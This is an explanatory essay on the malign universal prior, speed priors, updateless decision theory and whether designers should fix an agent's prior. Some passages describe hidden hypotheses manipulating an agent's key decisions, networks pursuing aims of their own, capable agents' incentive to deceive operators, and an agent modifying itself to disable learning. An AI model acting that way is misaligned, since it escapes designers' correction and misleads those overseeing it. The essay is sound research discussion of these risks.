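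He only partly changed his mind. For the argument to work, the reasoners' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early, and have a lot of spare computing power. Its inhabitants must care about influencing universes they will never visit, and may have to coordinate with other groups that have the same plan. Our own universe must be computable, and the agent in it must be able to reason about theirs. Wyeth concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

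David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that the malign-prior argument is a special case of a simpler one, according to the title of his entry in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts on the forum LessWrong. Reasoning about simulations can lead to a similar worry without the details of channels and codes. In a version by Dai that Wyeth quotes, a civilisation builds a trillion physical reconstructions of the agent's world, which obey the same physics as the original but contain hidden machines that can alter crucial events. If the starting conditions and the pointer to the right place take about as many bits for a reconstruction as for the original, each reconstruction has about as much weight as the original, and the trillion together far outweigh it.

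The agent should then expect its world to depart from ordinary physics at any moment. Dai argues that uneventful days don't count against this, because the civilisation can stop a reconstruction after interfering with it and start another that matches the original up to the present, so the reconstructions keep their combined weight. Wyeth responds that a hypothesis must also specify when the interference happens. Fewer than 1,024 moments have a description shorter than 10 bits, so moments that are simple to specify become rare over time, and the agent should eventually learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. He concedes that this could take many years and that the fear might persist around important decisions.

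### Could simulated reasoners know enough?

Sceptics object that the inhabitants of a program can't see its output. A Turing machine's printing rules are separate from the rules that run the simulated universe. If each of 80 printing instructions could print 0, print 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possible combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. The inhabitants can't remove this uncertainty, however intelligent they are. A place that looks special to them may have no connection with the output.

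Defenders reply that the inhabitants can write in many places at once, and that a camera on Earth is also an unlikely thing for a program to read. The inhabitants need only a channel easier to specify than the camera. Xu similarly answers the objection that life appears too late to control a simple channel from the beginning by noting that the straightforward hypothesis also has to skip most of history, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions. These replies show that the objections apply to both hypotheses, but not which hypothesis they weaken more.

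A more serious difficulty is that universal priors are uncomputable, whereas everything inside a program is computable. The reasoners can't simulate anyone who consults the real prior, so they have to study someone who uses an approximation. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, and programs that simulate a universe are slow, so the reasoners have little influence over the approximations they can study, although they do have influence over the real prior. They would also need to know which approximation the agent uses, since *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that approximations needn't converge.

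Exact simulation of the agent is also too slow to help the reasoners if the agent's predictor runs their universe. The simulation must then contain a slower copy of the reasoners, so by the time they see which of their outputs the agent reads, they have already produced it.

Defenders answer that rough knowledge would be enough. A chess program can play well with only a crude model of how its opponent thinks, and reasoners could likewise estimate what kinds of agents use simplicity priors and what decisions they face. This is plausible for general facts, but manipulating a particular decision might require much more detailed knowledge. When a universe has access to the predictions made about it, probabilistic models can keep those predictions consistent, but sometimes only by making them random, and a random message is useless for manipulation. Neither side has a formal model that settles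 how much the reasoners could learn.

They might also decide that the project isn't worth the effort. Simulating other universes takes a lot of resources, and groups with opposite aims could cancel each other out. Xu replies that the resources needed are roughly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that the group with the shortest description may dominate because weight falls exponentially with length. A hundred equally powerful groups could also agree to each act with 1% probability. Everyone who studies the argument might also avoid using such priors for decisions, which would leave nobody to manipulate. That would fail if the inhabitants of some universes had enormous computing power and started using the prior before noticing the danger.

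The reasoners may face competition from a harmless hypothesis. A program could use the prior's own weights directly and ignore streams that don't affect important decisions. It would get the same saving but contain no inhabitants who might act against the agent. Defenders of the argument think describing a universal prior inside itself takes more bits than describing a universe with life. Sceptics think the reasoners would need a similar number of extra bits.

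### Does the argument matter outside the ideal case?

In the title of his 2022 post, Charlie Steiner accepts that the prior is malign but adds "It's not a big deal". Xu himself acknowledges that the argument may be irrelevant in practice because the prior is so hard to compute. Wyeth's post was the newest entry on the LessWrong list as of its last update in February 2026.

A reviewer of Xu's post thinks the danger is much more general. In the reviewer's story, wizards summon an intelligent being with no memories to save their world. The being soon understands the world's physics but can't explain why it sees through its own eyes and not a milkmaid's. Its best explanation is that someone is simulating its point of view, so it sets out to please the simulators.

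The story requires a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses about the agent's own observations, and enough intelligence to estimate what other universes contain, but it doesn't require a universal prior. The reviewer attributes the problem to the second requirement, because a theory of physics then needs extra bits to specify which observations belong to the agent. Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks, and Christiano has proposed using human judgement to choose a better prior. But the danger would arise only if a network could do this sort of reasoning, and these informal arguments don't show that any existing network does.

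### Why a good record is no protection

Suppose the manipulative hypotheses have 99% of the weight and the straightforward one has 1%. As with the dogmatic threat, these shares don't change while all the hypotheses make the same predictions. Here the reasoners predict accurately as part of their plan, so the agent can't detect the plan from its record.

The loss bound still holds. If the true, straightforward hypothesis has 1% of the weight, the predictor can lose at most 6.6 bits more than that hypothesis from then on. If the data are deterministic, the predictor can therefore give the true next symbol a probability of one half or less at most six times. Six mistakes hardly matter in millions of routine forecasts, but the reasoners choose when the mistakes happen, and a single mistake may do serious harm if the agent is deciding which program to write and run next, as in Xu's example.

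A commenter on Wyeth's post cited a similar error bound to defend a computable version of the predictor, which limits both the length and the running time of programs. Another commenter replied that a hypothesis with goals of its own could wait any length of time before making a false prediction, and could also make false predictions about actions the agent was unlikely to take.

That second tactic is especially useful against an agent that acts. The reasoners can forecast ruin if it pulls the right lever and make accurate forecasts about the left one. In the earlier example of levers that gave rewards of 0.8 and 0.9, a little over 11% of the weight was enough to keep the agent on the left permanently. The reasoners lose no weight for their false forecast because the agent never pulls the right lever to test it.

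### Can a different prior remove them?

Changing the reference machine shifts every complexity by at most a constant, but whether manipulation occurs depends on that constant. In the invented example, a machine that described the reasoners' universe in 20 fewer bits, and changed nothing else, would make the manipulative hypothesis more probable than its rival.

A designer could try to pick a machine on which such universes have long descriptions. Xu shows how this can fail with an imaginary programming language that deletes every letter outside quotation marks unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Most programs become almost ten times as long. But the language still has Python's "exec" command, which takes 40 letters to write and then runs a whole program in quotation marks as ordinary Python. If the designer had built some protection into the new language, most of the shortest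 programs would bypass it this way. Every universal machine can emulate every other, although the code needed to do so may be long enough to make a difference.

The reasoners can also adapt to a change of machine. Xu expects them to target agents whose reference machines happen to give the reasoners' universe a short description, so a new machine may only change which group has the most influence. He suggests selecting the machine at random, using historical details so precise that the reasoners would find them hard to reproduce. He estimates that this would remove the 20 to 30 bits they gain by targeting favourable machines. The method fails if some universes can easily reproduce the history, or if different groups cooperate so that whichever group gains the most influence acts for them all.

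An agent that uses its current prior to choose the new one has a further problem, because the choice of a prior is exactly the sort of important decision that reasoners would want to influence. Suppose the agent compares two replacements, A, which removes the manipulative hypotheses, and B, which keeps them. The straightforward hypothesis predicts a value of 0.8 from A and 0.6 from B. The reasoners predict 0.1 from A and 0.9 from B. If their share of the weight is m, the agent prefers A only if

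0.8(1 − m) + 0.1m > 0.6(1 − m) + 0.9m

which requires m to be below 20%. Above that, the agent will recommend keeping the hypotheses that a revision was meant to remove, and its calculation will contain no error.

If the agent instead predicts what its designers would choose, without asking them, the prediction still comes from the same prior. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) makes this point about learning values from a human teacher. If outsiders can distort the agent's predictions about the teacher, they can distort the values it learns. Xu gives an extreme case, in which a desperate humanity uses the prior to construct a utility function that will govern the entire future. That function would probably represent aims held in some simulated universe.

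In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant suggested that an agent could refuse to let such reasoners influence it, which would remove their motive for trying. Another asked how the agent would know when to refuse. To the agent, a manipulative hypothesis is just a belief about the world, and any suspicion that its beliefs are manipulating it would be another belief based on the same prior.

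### Attempts to make induction benign

*Some problems with making induction benign* starts with a person who will spend a year thinking in a sealed room. A predictor uses some data to forecast what the person will say at the end, so that others can use the answer early. Simulated reasoners gain an advantage over ordinary hypotheses if only the reasoners take into account that the data are going into a predictor. One remedy is to build this fact into the prior, which gives a naturalised inductor, a predictor that considers which physical predictor it might be.

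This removes the reasoners' original advantage but makes their numbers matter. Alien civilisations could build many predictors, give them all the same starting data, and then send them a message of their choice. Most predictors with that starting data would then receive the aliens' message, so a naturalised inductor would expect it. Ruling out simulations wouldn't help, because aliens could use real planets as "zoos" and alter what the person in the room says.

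A designer could give more weight to predictors whose decisions affect more of the universe, since a natural Earth presumably has more influence than a planet in a zoo. The designer would have to know which parts of the universe matter before doing any induction. If the measure of importance were wrong, aliens could give their zoos control of a region that it overvalued. The post reports that its author and Christiano were pessimistic about getting the measure right.

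According to a comment on the post, the task has two parts. First, the designer tries to give the correct hypothesis about as much weight as the manipulative ones, perhaps by letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using almost no bits. "Find the place where this code is running" would then be a short way to locate the agent. Second, the agent has to act cautiously whenever its leading hypotheses disagree.

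The two parts depend on each other. Suppose the correct hypothesis is still a thousand times less probable than a single manipulative one. An agent like Cohen and Hutter's, which considers only the leading hypotheses that together make up 99% of the total weight, would leave out the correct one and see no disagreement. If it raised the threshold far enough to include hypotheses with tiny shares, it might find disagreement everywhere and never act without help.

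### Penalties for slow programs

A speed prior penalises running time as well as length. Grau-Moya and colleagues list it among the approximations to Solomonoff's method and credit it to work by Schmidhuber in 2002 and by Filan and colleagues in 2016. In Xu's description, the penalty is the logarithm of the running time, so the effective length of a program is

length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

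The next table continues the earlier example, again with invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Length | Steps | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate our universe and read the camera | 500 | 10^60 | 699 |
| Simulate the reasoners' universe and read their channel | 510 | 10^80 | 776 |
| Model only the camera's surroundings | 600 | 10^15 | 650 |
| Reason abstractly about what such reasoners would do | 580 | 10^20 | 646 |

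The penalty makes the reasoners' full simulation far less probable than a local model of the camera, as a designer would want. The last row shows how manipulation could return. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* warns that a compact, fast program might estimate the probability that Earth is in a zoo without simulating any aliens. A commenter doubted this, because such a program would still have to work out what the aliens want to say. Whether it could do that while staying compact and fast is as uncertain as the bit counts in the ideal case.

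Even a fast program may contain a manipulative one. Xu describes an argument by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about a program that classifies data by searching for a neural network and then running it. Searching for the fastest network might take longer than finding and running a slower one, so a penalty on total time can favour a network that spends some of its computation on aims of its own.

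Harsher penalties leave less room for this. The 2017 post reports Christiano's view that neural networks without weight sharing are probably benign. In such a network, every step of computation needs its own parameters, so a long calculation requires a long description. But many regularities come from processes that repeat the same step many times, and these would need long descriptions too. Strict time limits have a related drawback. A commenter on Wyeth's post points out that they would usually exclude a full simulation of our universe. The predictor would then have to rely on faster approximations, and the error bound would compare it only with those.

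## Why does an updateless agent stay bound to its first prior?

When a manipulative hypothesis makes a false prediction, a Bayesian agent that sees the mistake reduces the hypothesis's weight. An updateless agent also sees the mistake but keeps using its original weights to choose its actions. It picks the policy with the highest expected value under its first prior and follows it whatever it observes. In some situations, agents that do this end up richer than agents that update.

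### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

Paying now brings you nothing. Before the toss, though, being someone who pays had an expected value of

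½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses had an expected value of zero. Had you known about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. Nesov excludes this by having you hear of the deal only after the toss. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* says that the two most common decision theories both refuse at this point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand.

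The case for paying is stronger in a symmetrical version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. People who pay always finish $9,900 ahead, while people who refuse get nothing.

### How an updateless agent uses evidence

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed the design later called updateless decision theory (UDT). The agent is a program that takes everything it has observed as input and returns an action. To choose an action, it works out what would follow from each possible output for that input in every world it cares about, and it never changes the weights it gives those worlds.

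We can see when this differs from ordinary Bayesian choice by splitting a policy's value in two. For any observation o,

V(π) = Σ P(h) · U(π, h) over worlds h where o occurs + Σ P(h) · U(π, h) over worlds where it doesn't

where P is the first prior and U(π, h) is what the policy π achieves in h. If the agent's response to o makes no difference in worlds where o doesn't occur, it can ignore the second sum. Dividing the first sum by the probability of o turns the prior weights into conditional credences without changing which response is best, so the updateless agent acts exactly as a Bayesian would. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent draws them one at a time and earns a logarithmic score for its forecasts of the next colour. The best policy over all possible orders is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, so after one red ball the agent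 says 4/9.

In the mugging, the second sum matters because the $10,000 in the heads world depends on what the agent would do on tails. The heads world therefore keeps its weight of one half in the calculation, even though the agent has seen the coin land tails.

So the decision can depend on worlds that the agent knows it isn't in. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the prior gives No-mega a probability of p and Omega the rest, paying Omega is better only if

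4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p

which requires p to be below about 33%. An updateless agent whose prior put No-mega at 40% would refuse Omega, although it can see that it has met Omega.

### A year of payments on one coin

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a scenario in which Omega returns every week with the same request for payment over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

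After a year, an updateless agent that saw tails has paid $5,200. Under its first prior, the policy of paying for that year was worth ½ × $520,000 − ½ × $5,200 = $257,400, and paying in week 53 is worth another $4,950. The agent remembers the coin and every payment, but neither changes this calculation. Demski assumes that utility is linear in money, with later dollars discounted to keep the totals finite. If Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent would pay forever for the sake of a logically impossible world.

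Some people do not find this disturbing. Commenters pointed out that it resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and Demski agrees that the two are equivalent for UDT. He now finds another of his examples more persuasive. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward any agent whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. An updateless agent that finds itself on Earth will then refuse to pay Omega if the lizards' reward exceeds $4,950.

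If each day's observations were twice as probable on Earth as in Lizard World, an ordinary Bayesian's weight on Lizard World would fall from a half to under a thousandth in ten days. An updateless agent's weight would still be a half after ten years. Evidence can therefore outweigh a Bayesian's first prior, but it can't outweigh an updateless agent's when another world responds to the agent's policy.

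One commenter objected that Bayesians have a similar problem, since someone might give a high prior to a god who never intervenes but rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that evidence may count against such a god, a preference for simplicity may penalise it, and a designer can correct the agent's estimates of value through feedback. But an updateless agent considers only the prior weight of Lizard World, which evidence and feedback don't change. Simplicity may not help much either, because the lizards could reward behaviour in many worlds, and the hypothesis then needn't use bits to specify Earth.

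Another commenter suggested that worlds that reward a policy might cancel out worlds that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, but he doubts that everything cancels. He still expects an updateless agent with a broad prior to often respond more to imaginary worlds than to what it knows about its own world. Nobody has calculated the net effect for any actual prior.

### When updateless agents meet

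In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto (2024) argues that an agent that freezes its prior can also lock in serious mistakes about other agents. He uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose each driver loses 10 in a crash, 1 by swerving while the other goes straight, and nothing by going straight while the other swerves. A driver who waits to see what the other does never loses more than 1. But an opponent who knows this will go straight, so the driver may do better by committing to go straight before looking.

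If a driver assigns probability q to the opponent having already made the same commitment, committing has an expected loss of 10q, which is less than 1 when q is below 10%. Two drivers who each put q at 5% will therefore commit, and both will lose 10. Either could have noticed the danger by thinking longer about the other. However, a driver who lets such thoughts affect its choice gives the opponent some power over that choice, so thinking less can look better from the start. People in the field call this a commitment race.

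An agent might try to avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. Soto replies that if this decision depends on what the agent has learned, other agents can exploit the dependence, and that otherwise the agent is just following its prior.

In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no need to avoid information, because they can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted, so the information can't harm them. Soto agreed, and said he had called such agents "scared" of learning only as an illustration. He worries instead that the prior has to determine in advance which actions will depend on which facts. Because different priors determine this differently, two updateless agents may fail to coordinate even if each acts optimally by its own prior.

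Another commenter argued that updateless agents should do at least as well as ordinary ones, because they can adopt a policy of updating whenever that is best. Soto accepts that they can, but only if the policy looks best under the first prior, and he says they can't later switch to a different version of it. He also doubts that a prior fixed early would include enough of what matters in a world full of other complicated agents.

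The same discussion produced a proposal for dealing with bullies. The drivers first try to agree on a fair coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each an expected loss of 0.5. If the opponent has instead committed to going straight, the agent also goes straight with a probability just high enough to make the opponent regret the commitment, which is anything over 5% with the losses above. This raises the agent's own expected loss from 1 to about 1.45, so it is worthwhile only if it deters opponents from making the commitment. Soto thinks that this depends on the opponents' priors too, since an opponent might be equally determined to punish any idea of fairness that differs from its own.

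A commenter suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would still pay Omega when the coin was physical, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The commenter accepted that it would lose in muggings based on digits of pi. Soto doubts that a sharp line separates the two kinds of information, or that every rival would give up the advantage of not updating on calculations.

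### Revising the prior when awareness grows

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider an agent whose prior leaves out some possibilities. They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments before they have thought of every relevant possibility.

A closed-minded updateless agent keeps its original policy when it thinks of a new possibility. This may be impossible, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids the next move in its plan. An open-minded updateless agent writes a new prior over the longer list of possibilities, using the weights it now thinks it should have given them at the start. It then switches to the policy with the highest expected value under that prior, choosing only among policies consistent with what it has already done. The open-minded Bayesian in Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework also adds hypotheses, but it then conditions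 on the evidence, which the open-minded updateless agent doesn't do.

Macé and colleagues illustrate the idea with Chicken, using the same payoffs. Alice's opponent is a predictor that foresees her whole policy and moves first. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will go straight whatever it does, and goes straight if it foresees that she would give way. As far as Alice knows, all predictors are normal, so she plans to go straight and expects to lose nothing. But the predictor goes straight, and it occurs to Alice that some predictors may be crazy and go straight regardless of her policy. Suppose she decides that she should have given a 20% probability to facing a crazy predictor from the beginning.

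| Alice's policy when the predictor goes straight | Cost if it is normal (80%) | Cost if it is crazy (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight anyway | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Swerve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row contains a zero even though the predictor has already gone straight, because a normal predictor would have foreseen this policy and swerved. The open-minded Alice swerves because swerving has the lower expected loss.

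If Alice's prior were 5% instead of 20%, going straight would have an expected loss of 0.5, less than the loss of 1 from swerving, so she would keep going straight even with a car coming toward her. A Bayesian Alice who treated the predictor's move as settled would swerve at any prior, because she would lose 1 by swerving and 10 by going straight. An open-minded agent can replace its first prior with a better one, but it is then just as firmly bound to the new prior.

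### Why an agent can't always have both properties

Macé and colleagues define two properties that an open-minded agent might be expected to have:

- **Ex-ante optimality:** Whenever its awareness grows, the agent follows the available policy that has the highest expected value under its revised starting prior.
- **Unexploitability:** No adversary can profit by making the agent aware of something. An agent lacks this property if some type of adversary does best by expanding its awareness, and the agent's new best policy then does worse against that type than its old one, judged by the new prior.

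With a 20% weight on crazy predictors, ex-ante optimality requires Alice to swerve. A normal predictor foresees that going straight will make her think of crazy predictors and back down, so it goes straight. She loses 1 to an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. To be unexploitable, she has to go straight, but this has an expected loss of 2 under her revised prior, while swerving would lose only 1. Since she has no other options, no rule for choosing policies can guarantee both properties. If the weight on crazy predictors is below 10%, the conflict disappears because both properties allow her to go straight.

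An agent could be open-minded except where this would let someone exploit it. In this game, that agent would go straight and lose 10 to any crazy predictor it met, even though it now knows such predictors might exist. Macé and colleagues think this puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, and they prefer ex-ante optimality. Their preference seems reasonable in the example, because Alice can't tell which predictor she faces and loses less from being exploited than from crashing. It would be less attractive if she repeatedly met normal predictors that all used the same trick.

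They also note that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded. Open-mindedness may take more computation, or the agent may expect it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it currently rejects. Opponents may also find a closed-minded policy easier to predict, which makes it a more effective commitment. A commenter on Soto's post defended open-mindedness, arguing that an agent that knows of specific reasons why it would be harmful can include them in its calculation and stop being open-minded, but without such reasons it has no good reason to assume that stopping would be better.

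The proposal doesn't say how much weight a new possibility should get. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework, the ratios between the old hypotheses stay fixed. Macé and colleagues cite philosophers who deny that these ratios should always stay fixed, because a new idea can be relevant to how the old hypotheses compare.

### Demski's version

According to a comment on Demski's post, the original proposal let an agent revise its prior for two reasons: it became aware of a new possibility, or it reflected on the principles for setting priors. The first reason wouldn't stop the weekly payments to Omega, because the agent considered heads possible from the beginning. Demski goes further and wants old observations to count eventually.

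Demski calls one such rule Eventual Learning. Let Pₙ be the first prior conditioned on everything the agent had observed up to time n. At time t, the agent makes an updateless choice using P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. A standard updateless agent has f(t) = 0 forever, and an ordinary Bayesian has f(t) = t. Demski wants an agent that learns more slowly than the Bayesian, such as one that waits 20 weeks before it conditions on anything. The next table covers two cases in which Omega comes every week for a year. In one, it uses the same coin throughout, and in the other, it tosses a new coin each week.

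| Agent | Total paid if the one coin landed tails | Average net gain with a new coin each week |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions at once | $0 | $0 |
| Conditions after 20 weeks | $2,000 | $257,400 |
| Never conditions | $5,200 | $257,400 |

With new coins, the agent that waits never does worse, because it hasn't yet conditioned on the latest toss when Omega asks about it. It stops paying only when the payment would benefit a world it ruled out long ago. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that people who apply UDT to a problem usually assume the agent has already learned which problem it faces, and UDT with a broad prior may never learn this. He doesn't claim that every rational agent must follow Eventual Learning.

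He also sketches an alternative in which the worlds in the prior bargain with one another. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent chooses the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds. This is the Nash bargaining solution if both worlds would get nothing without an agreement.

| Payments | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
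|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

This agent pays twice and then refuses to pay again. Demski admits the idea needs a lot of work. In the ordinary counterfactual mugging, the agent in the tails world gets nothing in return for its money, so it has no reason to bargain unless the deal is part of a larger one.

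### Objections to letting old evidence count

An imaginary critic in Demski's post points out that an agent under Eventual Learning would want to turn the learning off. Before the toss, a plan to stop paying after week 20 gives up 32 × $4,950, or $158,400, of the first year's expected gain. An agent that can modify itself would therefore make itself fully updateless at the start, for the same reason that the dogmatic agent would refuse a better prior. Demski answers that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either. He also expects an agent with a broad prior to see, as he does, that many worlds in the prior are nonsensical and don't deserve permanent influence. The critic's standard is therefore unproven, but the agent in the mugging still has an incentive to turn the learning off.

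Demski also argues that people don't know exactly what their prior is, or which one they would endorse. If designers had narrowed the choice to two priors, they would want the AI to find out which was right and use it, not to compromise between the two forever. A commenter on the post replied that ordinary UDT already does this. If one envelope contains $100, the other costs its owner $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which, an updateless agent will plan to do the calculation and open the right one.

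Demski responded with the example of an AI that is unsure whether people value rainbows or puppies. It gives each possibility a weight of one half and will observe which is true. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Otherwise the result is worth nothing. In the last column of the table, the total under each set of values also includes the worth of what the AI would have made in the other possible world. Demski calls hypotheses like these nosy neighbours.

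| Policy | Expected value if only the actual world counts | Expected value if both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |

The updateless AI learns in the first case. In the second, it makes rainbows whatever it observes, because they are easier to produce. The commenter questioned whether such values make sense. Demski thinks they can, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because a broad prior would include such values anyway.

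Another commenter thought Demski wanted the benefits of both updating and not updating. The commenter argued that another agent might punish you for using any given observation, including one about which prior you endorse, and that you can't tell in advance which updates are safe. Demski replied that an agent that faces many such choices can update in some and not in others, and so get part of both benefits. The commenter accepted this but said that each choice still forces the same trade-off, so researchers should study which updates are safe in our actual circumstances instead of looking for a general rule.

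*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a more recent critique, points out that designers already know a lot about the world they live in. An updateless agent that started from a universal prior would sacrifice some of what it could achieve in that world to benefit worlds its designers have ruled out. The post compares this to the malign prior and considers it an alignment failure, because the agent's prior "never washes out" and its beliefs never merge with ours.

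The post also answers the common argument that updateless agents are worth building because an ordinary agent would choose to become updateless anyway. It agrees that a sufficiently powerful agent would want to stop updating on future observations, but sees no strong reason for the agent to discard what it already knows. The agent would then be bound to the beliefs it held when it switched. If it switched before Omega's toss, it would pay every week. If it had already seen tails, it would pay nothing, and if it had already seen that it was on Earth, the lizards would have no influence over it.

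## Should a designer fix the prior or let the agent improve it?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists four things the designers of a very capable AI have to settle: its goals, its decision theory, its epistemology, and whether people review its plans before it carries them out. Epistemology includes the choice of prior. Bostrom doesn't expect designers to get every choice right. He thinks they should aim for an agent sound enough to recognise its own faults, because such an agent could repair itself.

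An agent with a fixed universal prior can fall short of this. The dogmatic agent calculates perfectly but never repairs anything, and an updateless agent may act for the sake of the lizards even when it knows that it is on Earth. Letting the agent revise its prior could correct a bad prior, but it could also make a good one worse.

### What a fixed prior offers

Designers can examine a fixed prior before they switch the agent on. Anyone who knows the food inspector's prior can work out what she will believe after any series of tests. If she may rewrite the prior, they also have to predict the rewrites. Inspection has limits, since nobody can compute a universal mixture, Leike's Gödel prior gives the same outputs as a harmless one, and designers find only the faults they know how to look for.

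A fixed prior is also easier to prove things about. Nearly all convergence and regret bounds for universal agents assume one. When Sterkenburg and de Heide proved convergence for an agent that adds hypotheses, they had to assume a scheme that determined the additions in advance.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain why testing can't replace such proofs. They describe a genetic algorithm that was supposed to produce an oscillator and turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features of the board that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. They therefore want designers to state precisely what problem a system is meant to solve and explain why the system should solve it.

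They apply this to changes in credence. Ideal Bayesian inference is a precise target, so designers could ask a capable system for increasingly close approximations to it. If nobody yet understood probability theory, asking a system to find good ways of revising its credences would be much riskier. Asking it to improve its prior is closer to this riskier request, because there is no agreed account of what makes one prior better than another before any evidence arrives.

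Revision also requires a mechanism for changing the prior, which could be misused. Soares and Fallenstein expect capable agents to have incentives to deceive their operators by default, since more resources help with nearly any goal. If operators can change the prior, the agent gains from influencing what they think of each proposed change. Malign hypotheses could also influence the operators by giving misleading forecasts about the proposed changes. Fixing the prior removes this mechanism but leaves any malign hypotheses already in the prior.

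A prior might also be good enough without being right. Animals thrive with very poor models of the world, and people with confused theories have often acted well. These examples are less reassuring for a designer building a single powerful agent, because a species can survive the death of an animal whose model fails.

### Why designers might want revision

A designer's mistake in a fixed prior lasts as long as the agent does. The agent may avoid the better lever forever, or be unable to believe that a box solves the halting problem. Soares and Fallenstein assume that early AI systems will contain mistakes, and one of their three central challenges is building an agent that helps its programmers correct them.

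They also describe a gap in the theory of priors. Solomonoff and Hutter separate the agent from its environment, but a real agent's computer is part of the world it predicts. Its hypotheses should therefore be restricted to worlds that contain it. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote, they could not say which worlds those were or how to define a preference for simplicity among them. A designer who fixed a prior at that point would have done so without knowing which hypotheses to include or how to weight them.

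Confident views about reasoning have been wrong before. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a machine could calculate, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily, but could not play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. Soares and Fallenstein call the essay remarkably sophisticated in many ways. Yet in 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal procedure for playing chess, using a tree of possible moves.

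Dai's opinion of the universal prior has changed too. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalls that it once seemed an elegant solution to the philosophy of science, before he saw its problems. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists Solomonoff induction among the ideas he had found fault with. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 1% chance each year of discovering a serious fault in the best current theory of priors. The theory would then have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. A designer who fixes a prior for a very long-lived agent is betting that the true annual chance is far lower than 1%.

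A history of changed opinions supports revision only if the changes were mostly improvements. Dai believes they were, but in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) he calls this progress mysterious. A commenter on that post suggests it happens because ideas spread slowly through a network of people who have different blind spots and point out one another's errors. If so, an agent that revises its prior by thinking alone lacks what made human revisions work. Designers who don't know why people improved can't be confident of giving an agent the same ability.

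### A wager on correct epistemic standards

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai asked whether the wrongness of a prior is an objective truth. A designer who doesn't know the answer might still argue for revision with a wager. Correct epistemic standards would make some priors better than others for any mind, whatever it already believes. If such standards exist, an agent that can look for them may gain a great deal. If they don't, no prior is better than any other, so the agent loses little by looking.

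To put numbers on this, let the designers value outcomes from 0 to 100 and put the fixed prior at 60. Suppose that revision is worth 100 if there are correct standards and 59 if there aren't, because the agent wastes some effort. If p is the probability that there are, revision is better when

40p > 1 − p

which holds for any p above 2.4%. On these figures, even a designer who strongly doubts that there are correct standards should let the agent look.

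The first premise assumes that the agent can find correct standards if they exist. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks it reasonably likely that AIs can learn to do good philosophy, but says the biggest challenge is that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* illustrates the difficulty with a 2,048-bit number, which has exactly one prime factorisation whatever anybody believes. After running the best available algorithm for a century, someone has found only the factors 2 and 7, and suggests that what remains is prime. A hint then reveals another large factor. Finally, a hypnotist convinces the searcher that the answer is 2 × 2. The searcher needed outside information to make progress, but being open to it also made it possible for the hypnotist to mislead them.

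A designer has no test for a prior comparable to checking a proposed factor of a number by division. Improving the prior may help a pure predictor only modestly, but an agent could gain a lot if it stopped taking a groundless threat seriously.

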